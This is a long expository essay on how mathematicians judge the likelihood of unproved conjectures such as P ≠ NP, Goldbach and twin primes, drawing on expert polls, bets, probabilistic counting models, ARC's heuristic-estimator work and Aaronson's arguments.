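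A theorem by Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour tipped the balance for Knuth. It concerns classes of graphs (networks of points and lines) that are closed under deleting points, deleting lines and shrinking lines to points. Each such class has a finite list of forbidden graphs, and a graph belongs to the class exactly when it contains none of them. Checking for each forbidden graph takes polynomial time, so every such class has a polynomial-time test. But the theorem does not provide the list, and for most classes nobody knows it. Knuth expects P versus NP to be settled in a similar way, by a proof that a fast algorithm exists but with no way to find out what it is or how large M is.

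The theorem is a good reason to take unknown algorithms seriously, but Knuth's other two reasons seem weaker. One is that nobody has proved P ≠ NP, but nobody has found a fast algorithm for satisfiability either. The other is that there are a great many algorithms, but there are far more ways to label inputs "yes" or "no". Inputs of n bits can be labelled in 2^(2ⁿ) ways, and for any fixed M, algorithms limited to n^M steps can produce only a tiny fraction of these labellings once n is large enough. One of those algorithms may still produce the right labelling for satisfiability, but the number of algorithms is little evidence that one does.

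A commenter on Gasarch's blog post adds that the algorithm could not be completely unknown, because of a method due to Levin. The method runs every possible program at once, giving half the time to the first, a quarter to the second and so on, and checks whether each output solves the problem. If any program finds solutions in polynomial time, this method does too, though it may be slower by an astronomical constant factor. So if P = NP, people already have a polynomial-time method for finding solutions where they exist, but they don't know that it runs in polynomial time or what the exponent is.

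Knuth and many who vote P ≠ NP would agree that nobody will ever have a usable algorithm for these problems, but the polls count them on opposite sides.

### Forecasts of a date

The polls also asked when someone would resolve the problem. In 2002, 79 people answered directly. The 17 who chose a date before 2020 were wrong, as were several who named 2025. Counting "never" as later than any date, the median answer was in the 2030s in the first poll, the 2060s in the second and the 2050s in the third. In 2019, 26 people chose the 2020s, a decade with three years left.

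Hal Gabow was one of them. He reasoned that too many smart people were working on the problem for it to stay unsolved. Gasarch objected by asking whether the same reasoning implied that someone would solve the Riemann hypothesis soon, but Alpöge's proof came seven years later, with the help of an AI model. Ryan Krusinga had predicted in the same poll that advances in AI would lead to P versus NP being resolved sooner than people expected.

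As a graduate student in the 1970s, Michael Sipser bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold that someone would solve P versus NP by the end of the century. He paid up and told Gasarch that his new guess was around 2025, but that he would make no more bets.

### What a stake adds

A bet can reveal a credence because it has odds. Someone who will risk $97 to win $3 presumably gives the claim a credence of at least 97%, provided that they care only about the money and value a dollar equally whichever way it turns out. A stake without odds shows much less. In the 2002 poll, Stephen Fenner said he would bet $5,000 that nobody would solve P versus NP within 5 years, $1,000 for 10 years, $500 for 20 and $200 for 40. The falling stakes show that he was less sure about longer periods, but at even odds each bet implies only a credence above 50%. (He would have won the first three.)

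Another problem with bets on P ≠ NP is that they pay out only if someone finds a proof. Suppose a contract costs 90 cents and pays a dollar when someone proves P ≠ NP. A buyer who is certain of the claim gains about 11%, but a savings account at 3% interest would earn the same in under four years. If the proof is likely to take decades, even that buyer would earn more from the savings account, and the price will be a poor measure of whether experts are 90% or 99% confident.

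The best-known wager in the field was on whether a particular proof was correct. In August 2010, Vinay Deolalikar of HP Labs circulated a 103-page manuscript that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. In *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, Aaronson promised to add $200,000 of his own money if Deolalikar won the Clay prize for it. Aaronson already believed that P ≠ NP, but he was betting that the argument would fail, as earlier competent attempts had.

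Aaronson's offer to pay $200,000 if the claimed proof of P≠NP was right showed that he was confident, but it did not put a number on his confidence. *Aaronson's non-bet of non-confidence in P≠NP* (2010) points out that the offer was not really a bet, because he would win nothing if the proof was wrong. One commenter still estimated a probability by assuming that conveying his certainty was worth $100 to Aaronson. Dividing $100 by $200,000 gives a 0.05% chance that the proof was right. But Aaronson said he mainly wanted to stop the flood of emails about it, and if that was worth $2,000 to him, the same calculation gives 1%. He also said that a real proof would change his life so much that losing $200,000 would matter little by comparison, so the money would not have had its usual value to him in the one case where he had to pay.

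The offer also distracted from his reasons. Some readers called it nasty, and others accused him of seeking attention. Within days, Aaronson conceded in *The ethics of scientific betting* that the critics were right and that the bet seemed to have been counterproductive, because people's reactions depended entirely on what they thought of his motives. He later wrote in *Eight Signs A Claimed P≠NP Proof Is Wrong* that he probably should have stated his reasons at the start. His main reason was that some problems closely resemble satisfiability but have fast algorithms, and Deolalikar could not explain why his argument would not also "prove" that those were hard. Other experts could easily examine this objection, and it was more useful than the $200,000 offer for judging the manuscript. The offer expired on 1 January 2019, and Aaronson never had to pay.

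Noga Alon and Peter Sarnak's bet went wrong in another way. At a conference in Lausanne in the late 1980s, they disagreed about expanders, which are graphs with few lines that are still very well connected. If every point in a graph has d lines, the graph's second eigenvalue measures how well connected it is, and smaller values are better. In large graphs this value cannot fall much below 2√(d − 1), and the best expanders reach that limit. Sarnak, who had needed deep number theory to construct examples of the best expanders, bet that almost no graphs with d lines at every point reach the limit. Alon bet that almost all do, because properties that are hard to build by hand are often common in random graphs.

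Quanta Magazine's *New Proof Settles Decades-Old Bet About Connected Networks* (2025) reports how the bet ended. Jiaoyang Huang, Theo McKenzie and Horng-Tzer Yau proved that the proportion is about 69%. Both men had been wrong, though Alon joked that he was a little more correct because the figure is more than half. The terms were also too vague to settle much. Alon recalled that "we didn't even agree on what we are betting", and Sarnak does not remember the event. Both were leading experts with good reasons for their views, but an onlooker who had divided all their credence between those views would have given none to the right answer.

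## Counting arguments that put a number on a conjecture

For some conjectures, mathematicians can calculate a probability from the statement itself, without asking what anyone believes. They treat a fixed set of numbers as if it had been chosen at random with known probabilities, then calculate how likely the conjecture would be to hold. This is the most common kind of heuristic argument, a non-rigorous argument about how likely a claim is to be true.

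### Treating the primes as random

Gowers notes that the primes appear sporadically and that nobody has found a natural formula for the nth one. But the prime number theorem gives a simple rule for their average density. About one in every ln N whole numbers near N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near 10¹⁸, that is about one in 41.

In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér turned this rule into a model that puts each whole number x from 3 upwards into a set with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. The set will have about the same density as the primes and no other structure. If a statement holds for almost every set made this way, the model predicts that it also holds for the primes.

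### Twin primes

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Cramér's model replaces the primes with a random set that includes each number near N independently with probability 1/ln N. Two numbers near N that differ by 2 are therefore both in the set with probability 1/ln²N, so the expected number of such pairs up to N is about N/ln²N. This grows without limit, and the model gives the conjecture a probability of 1.

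The independence assumption is wrong for real primes. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. G. H. Hardy and John Littlewood published a correction in 1923 that allows for every possible divisor. For example, neither x nor x + 2 can be a multiple of 3 (apart from 3 itself), so x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, since a remainder of 0 rules out x and a remainder of 1 rules out x + 2. The chance of this is 1/3, whereas independence would make it 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, so the count must be multiplied by 3/4. For any odd prime p the factor is (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which is 15/16 for 5, 35/36 for 7 and approaches 1 as p grows. The product of all these factors and the factor of 2 for evenness is about 1.3203.

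Computers have counted the twin primes below 10¹⁸:

| Method | Pairs below 10¹⁸, in trillions |
|---|---|
| N/ln²N | 582 |
| Adding up 1/ln²x for every x up to N | 612 |
| The same sum times 1.3203 | 808.675901 |
| Actual count | 808.675889 |

The second row allows for smaller numbers being more likely to be prime. With the Hardy–Littlewood factor, the prediction is off by about 13 million pairs, or less than two parts in a hundred million. Even if the pairs were random draws with these odds, the count would typically differ from its average by about 28 million.

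A proof of the twin prime conjecture still looks far off. 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, interviewed Weijie Su, a statistician at OpenAI who had used an AI model to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186. The previous record, set in 2014, was 246. Su said his result did not remove the fundamental obstacle to reaching a gap of 2. The counting argument is much easier than a proof because it only has to allow for the dependences people have noticed, whereas a proof has to rule out all the others.

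### Goldbach's conjecture beyond the checked range

A similar count estimates how many exceptions to Goldbach's conjecture to expect above 4 × 10¹⁸, where the computer checks stop. An even number n just past that limit can be split into two smaller whole numbers in about 2 × 10¹⁸ ways. Since ln n is about 42.8, the probability that both numbers in a split are prime is roughly 1 in 1,835, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ pairs of primes. Correcting for divisibility raises this to about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for even numbers with no small odd prime factors, which have the fewest pairs. Multiples of 3 have about twice as many, because if n is a multiple of 3 and p is not, then n − p is not one either.

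A number n is a counterexample only if all of these splits fail. When there are many independent, unlikely events and m of them are expected to happen, the chance that none does is about e⁻ᵐ. Here m is about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, so the chance is a decimal with more than 600 trillion zeros between the point and the first nonzero digit.

Infinitely many even numbers remain unchecked, but each is slightly less likely than the one before to be an exception to Goldbach's conjecture. Their chances add up to only about 1,500 times the chance for the first unchecked number, which removes three of the 600 trillion zeros after the decimal point.

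The model is much less reassuring for small numbers. It predicts about 3.6 pairs of primes for 128, which leaves about a 3% chance of there being none. There are three (19 + 109, 31 + 97 and 61 + 67). The philosopher Alan Baker argued that the computer checks should not raise anyone's confidence much, because small numbers may be unrepresentative. But if the random model is roughly right, nearly all the risk of a counterexample was in those small numbers, and the checks found none there.

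Nobody should assign Goldbach's conjecture a probability of 1 minus e^(−1.4 × 10¹⁵), because almost all the remaining doubt is about the model. The best reason to trust the model is its record. Gowers points to tables of how many ways each even number can be written as the sum of two primes, which match the corrected prediction almost exactly. These tables test a much more general claim than Goldbach's, and a precise prediction of the number of ways could fail in many more ways than a prediction that there is at least one. He thinks this leaves virtually no room for doubt, which seems right.

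### The presumption of independence

Both calculations presume independence, a step that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) name and generalize in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If you have estimates for the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, you presume they are independent and multiply, then revise the estimate if you later notice a relation. Similarly, for quantities X and Y, the expected value of XY is by default the expected value of X times that of Y. They credit Terence Tao with an earlier statement of the rule and want to formalize it. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that hopes to use such arguments to predict how AI systems behave.

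The rule can also justify a middling credence in a mathematical claim. One such claim is that some 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, produces an output of all zeros. The output is always 256 bits long, so if its bits behave like coin tosses, each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. The expected number of such inputs is therefore exactly 1, and the chance that at least one exists is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

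Christiano and colleagues separate two reasons why such an estimate could be wrong. The probability from a count accounts for only the first, which is chance. For example, the corrected count predicts about 1.6 pairs of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The second, which they call defeasibility, is that somebody may notice a dependence that changes the estimate completely. Their example is pairs of primes that differ by 1. The naive count is again N/ln²N, which gives probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs, until someone notices that one of x and x + 1 is always even, so the only pair is 2 and 3.

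These arguments are available for a large share of open problems, at least in number theory. Christiano and colleagues took a random sample of the 105 pages in Wikipedia's category of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than 75%. About 30% needed only Cramér's model. They advise against taking these figures too seriously, partly because nobody can yet measure how often an equally convincing argument could be made for a false claim.

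Their proposed formal version is a "heuristic estimator", a program that plays the part for heuristic arguments that a proof checker plays for proofs. A proof checker has no opinion on a claim until it receives a valid proof. A heuristic estimator takes a claim or a quantity together with any set of arguments, including none, and always returns a best guess. It should have six properties:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
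- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- Once it has a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, it never gives X a negative estimate, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments does not change its estimate.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

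In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. Simple candidates fail quickly, even though the properties look undemanding. For example, one estimator always guesses the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. This estimator gives 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Those estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1.

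Presuming independence everywhere can give wrong estimates. In one logic circuit with three inputs, it gives a 30/64 (47%) chance that the output is 1. The true chance is 25%, and the estimate is off because two of the gates share an input, which makes them correlated. An estimator can do better by tracking such correlations, but the best version available at the time sometimes returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

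They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Say you want to estimate A + B + C, where each is either +1 or −1. You start at 0, and a proof that A = 1 moves you to 1. If B and C are both −1, the answer is −1 and the proof has taken you further from it. Someone who picks which arguments to show you can usually mislead you in this way, even if every argument is valid.

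A logical inductor, the idealised market described earlier, would not solve the problem. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would not raise its price for the twin prime conjecture when shown the count above. It would give weight to such counts only after many of them had predicted well. They think human mathematicians are in much the same position.

### What has happened since 2022

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed a further property, that an estimator should not be able to easily predict its own errors. If it could, it should already have corrected for them.

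ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* examines Gowers's suggestion that extreme coincidences always have an explanation. It concerns circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and in a random circuit each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output. The expected number that do is therefore about 2ⁿ, and by the same formula as for Goldbach, the chance that none do is about e to the power −2ⁿ. ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check, while 99% of random circuits have no explanation that the program would accept. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false. ARC also thinks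 that its conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

More recent work focuses on neural networks. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its internal structure, at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs for the same time. ARC hopes this will help with rare events. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing it in random tests would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million runs are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately and multiply them.

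Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) reached this goal for networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method goes through a network layer by layer, tracking averages, correlations and some more complicated dependences, and ignoring the rest. They proved that for networks of a fixed depth and a strict enough error limit, the method is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of compute, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

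This is good evidence that presuming independence can be precise when someone has worked out which dependences matter. But random weights are the easy case because they contain little hidden structure, and a famous conjecture is more like a trained network. In an overview published by ARC, one of its researchers admits that the organisation does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it in an estimator. Mathematicians still have to judge for themselves which dependences an argument needs to include.

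### The Mertens conjecture

The random model correctly predicted that the Mertens conjecture is false, despite a great deal of numerical evidence for the conjecture. Each whole number scores 0 if it is divisible by a square larger than 1, and otherwise +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. M(n) is the total of the scores from 1 to n. Thomas Stieltjes in 1885 and Franz Mertens in 1897 conjectured that M(n) always stays between −√n and √n for n above 1. Computers have since checked every n up to 10¹⁶ without finding an exception. For n above 200 in that range, M(n) never reaches 60% of √n in either direction.

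Suppose that the non-zero scores, which belong to about 61% of whole numbers, were fair coin tosses. Their total up to n would typically have a size proportional to √n, but its largest swings would grow like √(n ln ln n), which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. The total would therefore be certain to cross Mertens's limit eventually, so the conjecture has a probability of zero under this model. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that the conjecture is false. Their proof does not identify a value of n at which it fails, and nobody has found one since.

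The coin-toss model was right that the conjecture fails, but badly wrong about how soon. Under that model, M(n) would be outside the limit about a fifth of the time, and would almost certainly have crossed it long before 10¹⁶. The real scores balance out much better than coin tosses do. A later estimate by Steve Gonek, which takes more of the known structure of the primes into account, has the swings growing more slowly than in the coin-toss model but still without bound.

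Numerical checks were much weaker evidence here than for Goldbach's conjecture. The Goldbach model puts nearly all the risk of a counterexample on small numbers, so a check that reaches far enough removes it. With Mertens, the risk remains however far a check reaches, and it comes from a quantity, √(ln ln n), that grows so slowly that it is only about 1.9 at n = 10¹⁶.

In 1923, Hardy and Littlewood proposed two conjectures that mathematicians later proved contradict each other. The first extends the twin prime count to other patterns of primes. The second says that a stretch of y consecutive numbers never contains more primes than the numbers from 1 to y, which seems plausible because primes become rarer as numbers grow. Neither has been settled, but most number theorists favor the first and expect the second to fail at some very large number.

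### Where the random model breaks down

Counts can also give the wrong answer. Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. According to Christiano and colleagues, Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam showed that the theorem would almost surely hold if random sets of similar density replaced the perfect powers. A simple count does suggest few or no solutions for fourth powers and above, but for cubes it suggests infinitely many. There are about N³ ways to choose a, b and c up to N, and a³ + b³ − c³ is typically about as large as N³, so it should equal zero a roughly constant number of times for each doubling of N. Leonhard Euler showed in the 18th century that there are no solutions for cubes. The count fails because it uses only the sizes of the cubes and leaves out their algebraic structure.

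A more surprising failure involved the primes themselves. Near x = 10¹⁸, an interval starting at x with length (ln x)³ covers about 71,000 numbers and should contain about 1,700 primes. Cramér's model predicts that as x grows, the percentage error in this kind of estimate shrinks to zero for every such interval. Helmut Maier disproved this in 1985 by showing that, however large x gets, some intervals contain too many primes by at least a fixed percentage, and others too few by at least a fixed percentage. Maier's result also holds if any other power above 1 replaces the cube.

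The cause is divisibility by small primes. The numbers with no prime factor below some limit form a pattern that repeats forever, and some short stretches of the pattern contain more of these numbers than average. Primes are spread about evenly among these numbers, so some repeats of such a stretch must contain too many primes for Cramér's model, which has no such pattern. A simple calculation also shows that divisibility by different primes is not fully independent. A number x is prime if no prime up to √x divides it, but multiplying the chances 1 − 1/p that each such prime p does not divide x gives 1.12/ln x, which is 12% too high.

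Number theorists had known since Hardy and Littlewood that small divisors matter, but they had expected the effect to average out over intervals this long. Christiano and colleagues mention that experts now usually trust Cramér's model only for "global" questions, and that they decide informally which questions count as global. Maier's theorem only slightly weakens the case for Goldbach's conjecture. It shows that the model's predictions are off by a fixed percentage in some short intervals, whereas a counterexample to Goldbach would need a number with an expected 10¹⁵ pairs of primes to have none. The size of the error needed to reverse the conclusion is therefore a better guide to confidence than the tiny probability the calculation gives.

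### What a count needs

A counting argument needs a claim precise enough that one can define an exception and add up the chances of one. It also needs many nearly independent chances, because the extreme probabilities come entirely from multiplying them. Someone also has to know the main dependences well enough to correct for them, preferably with a prediction that has already matched real data.

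P ≠ NP is stated precisely but has little else that a counting argument needs. If one of the thousands of NP-complete problems has a fast algorithm, they all do, so together they give the conjecture only one chance to fail. Comparing the number of algorithms with the number of labellings, as in the reply to Knuth, suggests that a random labelling has no fast algorithm, but the labels in an NP problem are not random. The same comparison would suggest that no fast algorithm can tell whether a number is prime, but Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found one in 2002.

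## How related results change belief in a conjecture

Most of the experts' confidence in P ≠ NP comes from results about other problems, because no counting argument gives the conjecture a probability. Such results can raise or lower a conjecture's plausibility without settling it, but it is hard to decide by how much.

### Pólya's patterns

The mathematician George Pólya wrote down rules for this kind of reasoning in the 1950s. Gowers follows the philosopher David Corfield in treating them as a form of Bayesian updating. The basic rule is that a conjecture becomes more credible when somebody proves one of its consequences, and much more credible if the consequence had seemed unlikely. Proving a consequence that had a 90% chance of being true even if the conjecture were false multiplies the conjecture's odds by only 1.1, while proving one that had a 1% chance multiplies them by 100.

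One of Pólya's examples is Leonhard Euler's work on the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … In the 1730s Euler treated the sine function as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many roots, a step he could not justify, and concluded that the sum is π²/6. This matched the value he had already calculated to several decimal places. The same method gave him 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + … = π/4, which Leibniz had found in a different way. A faulty method would have been very unlikely to give the correct value for both sums, so Euler had good reason to trust his answer before he could prove it.

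Pólya also had rules for weaker links. If somebody refutes a stronger claim that would have implied the conjecture, the conjecture becomes less credible, because one way for it to be true has been ruled out. If somebody proves a claim that merely resembles the conjecture, the conjecture becomes a little more credible. These rules give only the direction of the change, so mathematicians have to judge its size themselves.

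### Credence in a reason

Gowers also proposes that mathematicians who call a conjecture "probably true" are mostly judging how likely it is that there is a reason for it to be true. He connects reasons to truth with a "no-miracle" principle, under which no surprising mathematical statement is true merely by accident.

Gowers applies this to the digits of π. A number is normal if every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits, so 137, for instance, makes up one in a thousand of the three-digit strings. Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, but when Gowers wrote in 2023, nobody could even rule out that all its digits are 0 or 1 from some point on. He argues that any bias in the digits would need a reason, and that almost all the reasons he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. People had calculated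 62.8 trillion digits by then and seen no sign of bias.

Gowers argues that the number e^(π√163), which is so close to a whole number that its first twelve decimal places are all nines, does not count against his second step, because there is a reason for the nines. The number is the sum of a series that starts with two whole numbers, 640320³ and 744, and continues with extremely small terms. The nines are also a pattern that lasts a long time and then stops, whereas a bias in the digits of π would have to start only after trillions of digits. He finds it very hard to imagine what a proof of such a bias could look like.

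Gowers limits the no-miracle principle to "natural" statements, roughly those with few arbitrary constants, because a very improbable statement can be true for no interesting reason. For example, anyone can calculate a thousand digits of π and then state that π has exactly those digits. Judging what is natural takes experience, as does choosing a comparison class. The proposal doesn't remove the puzzle of logical omniscience, because whether a reason exists is also already fixed. It does help explain why mathematicians pay so much attention to coincidences, since a recurring coincidence suggests an undiscovered reason.

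### Many surprises at once

Aaronson's *Reasons to believe* (2006) gave ten arguments for P ≠ NP. The simplest was that decades of work had produced no fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem. A commenter replied that the arguments seemed equally consistent with P = NP if the polynomial running times had an enormous exponent. Aaronson agreed about four of the ten, including the argument that if P = NP, anyone who could appreciate a symphony could write one. He argued that the other six count against any polynomial-time algorithm, however slow.

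One of those six concerns two larger classes. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and EXP contains those it can solve in exponential time. In the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, each class contains the one before it. Computer scientists have proved that P and EXP are different, so at least one of the last three classes must be strictly larger than the one before it. Aaronson asks why, in that case, all three shouldn't be. This argument is fairly weak. If each of the three independently had a 50% chance of being strictly larger, learning that at least one of them is strictly larger would raise the probability that P and NP differ from 50% to only 57%.

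Aaronson's argument from multiple surprises looks much stronger. If P = NP, six astonishing things would all have to be true:

- Factoring whole numbers would be easy.
- Reversing one-way functions, which are easy to compute but supposedly hard to undo, would be no harder than factoring.
- Solving NP-complete problems on typical inputs would be no harder than reversing one-way functions.
- Solving them on the worst inputs would be no harder than on typical ones.
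- Every problem in NP would have circuits of polynomial size.
- "No" answers to NP problems would have short certificates, just as "yes" answers do.

If each of these had a 30% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be about 0.07%.

The six consequences are not independent, because P = NP would make all of them true. Someone who starts by giving P = NP a 50% chance must give at least 50% to each consequence and to all six together. Multiplying six chances of 50% gives 1 in 64 for all six together, which is inconsistent with that starting belief. The multiplication works only for someone who already has separate reasons to doubt each consequence.

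One commenter objected that the consequences were much less surprising than P = NP. Aaronson replied that the argument was a consistency check. Nobody should believe P = NP more strongly than they believe any one of its consequences, and this upper limit falls towards the product of the separate probabilities only to the extent that the consequences seem independent. He added that anyone whose beliefs already pass this check can ignore the argument. That defence is sensible, but it makes the argument much less useful. The check would rule out giving P = NP a 50% chance while giving short certificates for "no" answers only 5%. And the first consequence on the list, a fast factoring algorithm, would be only a fairly mild surprise, since about a third of the people Gasarch counted as experts in his 2019 poll thought that one exists.

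The same correlation weakens a popular argument for P ≠ NP, that thousands of different NP-complete problems could hardly all have fast algorithms. In *Why Believe That P=NP Is Impossible?*, Lipton (2009) lists this among the reasons people give. Gowers, who believes P ≠ NP, wrote in the comments that the argument is "completely unconvincing" once somebody has proved that NP-complete problems exist. He said one might just as well argue that NP-complete problems are highly unlikely to exist, and yet they do.

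### Thresholds that meet but do not cross

In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* (March 2014), Aaronson put the chance that P ≠ NP nearer 99% than 50%. He set aside his 2006 list and rested most of the case on a different argument. By then researchers had shown that tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete and that tens of thousands of others have fast algorithms. A fast way to translate just one of the NP-complete problems into one of the easy ones would prove P = NP. Aaronson was impressed by how often researchers had come close to finding such a translation without succeeding.

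Gasarch described the simplest case on Computational Complexity the same month. In Max 3-SAT, you set yes-or-no variables to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, and each condition can be satisfied in three ways. If you set the variables by tossing coins, all three ways fail one time in eight, so you satisfy 7/8 of the conditions on average. Howard Karloff and Uri Zwick found a fast algorithm that satisfies at least 7/8 as many conditions as the best possible setting does. Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction above 7/8 is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would prove P = NP. If his proof had also worked at exactly 7/8, Karloff and Zwick's algorithm would have proved P = NP.

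Aaronson's own example is Set Cover, where you have a collection of overlapping groups and want the fewest that together include all n members. A simple method, which keeps adding whichever group brings in the most new members, never needs more than about ln n times the fewest possible, or about seven times for a thousand members. Other researchers later proved, by completely different means, that guaranteeing even a slightly better factor, 0.99 ln n, is NP-hard. The algorithm and the hardness proof again stop at the same point. Aaronson calls this boundary an "invisible electric fence" and says he could give endless examples.

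(The blog on which Lipton writes had published a similar argument two years earlier, about problems that ask how many solutions there are. *why we lose sleep some nights* (2012) notes that proofs of hardness for these problems "miraculously" avoid every special case that has a fast algorithm, although the proofs and the algorithms have no direct connection.)

If P = NP, any of these near misses might have produced a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. Suppose that under P = NP each near miss had a 5% chance of producing one. Forty independent near misses would then give a Bayes factor of 1/0.95⁴⁰, or nearly 8, in favour of P ≠ NP. But the near misses are not independent, because the hardness proofs share many techniques, as do the algorithms. If the forty are worth only five independent tests, the factor falls to about 1.3. The 5% is also a guess.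 If P = NP only because of an algorithm completely unlike the known ones, known methods might have had almost no chance of producing such an algorithm, and the factor would be close to 1.

### Motl's even odds

Aaronson wrote the 2014 case partly in answer to Luboš Motl, a former physicist, who held that without a proof the odds on P ≠ NP are about 50-50. Motl accepted that partial evidence exists in physics and in continuous mathematics, and he gave the Riemann hypothesis a 99.9% chance of being true. But he argued that in discrete mathematics each question is independent of every other, so no amount of experience helps with the next one. He suspected that computer scientists had come to believe no fast algorithm exists because they had failed to find one.

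This cannot be right as a general claim about discrete mathematics. Aaronson pointed out that the Riemann hypothesis is about how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. In the comments, Greg Kuperberg gave the example of 8¹⁷³⁶⁸⁷ − 7¹⁷³⁶⁸⁷, which nobody had proved to be prime but which repeatedly passes a standard randomised primality test. A composite number passes each round at most a quarter of the time, so its chance of passing twenty rounds is less than one in a trillion.

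Joshua Zelinsky found a contradiction in giving every such question even odds. NP lies inside PSPACE, so if P ≠ NP then P ≠ PSPACE. Someone who gives both of these claims 50% must therefore rule out the possibility that P = NP but P ≠ PSPACE, which is a strong opinion to hold while saying there is no evidence. Zelinsky also answered the charge that the experts were making excuses by pointing out that most of them believe every problem with a fast randomised algorithm also has a fast ordinary one, even though they have searched hard for ordinary ones for some of these problems and failed. Motl replied that this only showed the experts were inconsistent.

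Motl's narrower claim is harder to answer. He allowed that partial evidence exists when a claim makes many separate, testable predictions, but he denied that P ≠ NP makes any prediction that wouldn't hold equally well if P = NP. Kuperberg's example doesn't help here, because nobody can run random tests on P ≠ NP. The thresholds do provide such a prediction, but how strongly they support P ≠ NP depends on how likely a crossing would have been if P = NP.

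Motl also argued against dismissing very slow algorithms, and criticized Windows on Theory's *Reasons to care* (2013) for discounting one that solves satisfiability in n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. The post's author still thought such an algorithm extremely unlikely, but expected that its discovery would justify a huge research effort to speed it up.

Others argue for even odds because nobody has found a fast algorithm and nobody has proved that there isn't one, so the two failures seem to cancel out. Aaronson had already answered this in 2006 by pointing out that proving no algorithm works is generally much harder than finding one that does. Theorists can also explain in detail which obstacles a proof of P ≠ NP has to get past, while someone who believes P = NP has no comparable explanation of why nobody has found the algorithm.

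### Would the same reasoning have failed before?

Lipton and Regan (2014) raised a more serious challenge a week later in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?*, asking whether Aaronson's reasoning would have misled people about a problem that turned out to be easy. Their example is semidefinite programming, a method of optimisation in which the unknowns form a grid of numbers that must satisfy certain constraints. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan published a polynomial-time algorithm for a simpler version, linear programming, and his ideas extend to semidefinite programs, at least for finding very close approximate solutions.

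Lipton and Regan imagine theorists in the late 1970s who do not have Khachiyan's algorithm but know what would follow from it. One consequence concerns Max Cut, the problem of splitting a network into two parts so that as many links as possible run between them. Fast semidefinite programming makes it possible to find a split with at least 87.8% as many links between the parts as the best split, while guaranteeing 94.1% is NP-hard. These theorists might have wondered why such a simple problem would go from easy to hard between two such odd numbers, and might have wrongly concluded that semidefinite programming must be hard.

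Aaronson replied in the comments that practical methods had solved linear programs quickly for years before Khachiyan, so nobody had much reason to think they were hard. Many of the problems these methods solve also have fast algorithms that don't use them. Like an earlier commenter, he thought Lipton and Regan had the argument backwards. He was describing exactly the pattern in which an easy method works up to a certain point, with NP-hardness beyond it. That pattern would have led the imaginary theorists to conclude that semidefinite programming is not NP-complete, as nearly everyone believes today. Regan conceded that the facts might support Aaronson.

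Their example now supports Aaronson's position better than their own. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain puzzles are NP-hard to solve even very roughly. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that the same work directly proves the best possible hardness result for Max Cut. The hardness bound has therefore come down from 94.1% to 87.8%, which matches what the algorithm achieves.

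Gowers doesn't believe that P = NP, but he offered the best defence of it in the same comment thread. He suggested that the known algorithms, and the translations between problems, might all belong to some special part of P. The fence would then separate NP-complete problems from that part, not from P as a whole. Aaronson replied that P would then be "severed into two", with ordinary algorithms on one side and a single strange one on the other, which he thinks is too unnatural to be likely. Gowers thought that someone who started at 50-50 should end up about 99.9% confident that P ≠ NP, a Bayes factor of about 1,000. He was persuaded mainly by how quickly a few simple operations, repeated many times, produce behaviour that looks completely random.

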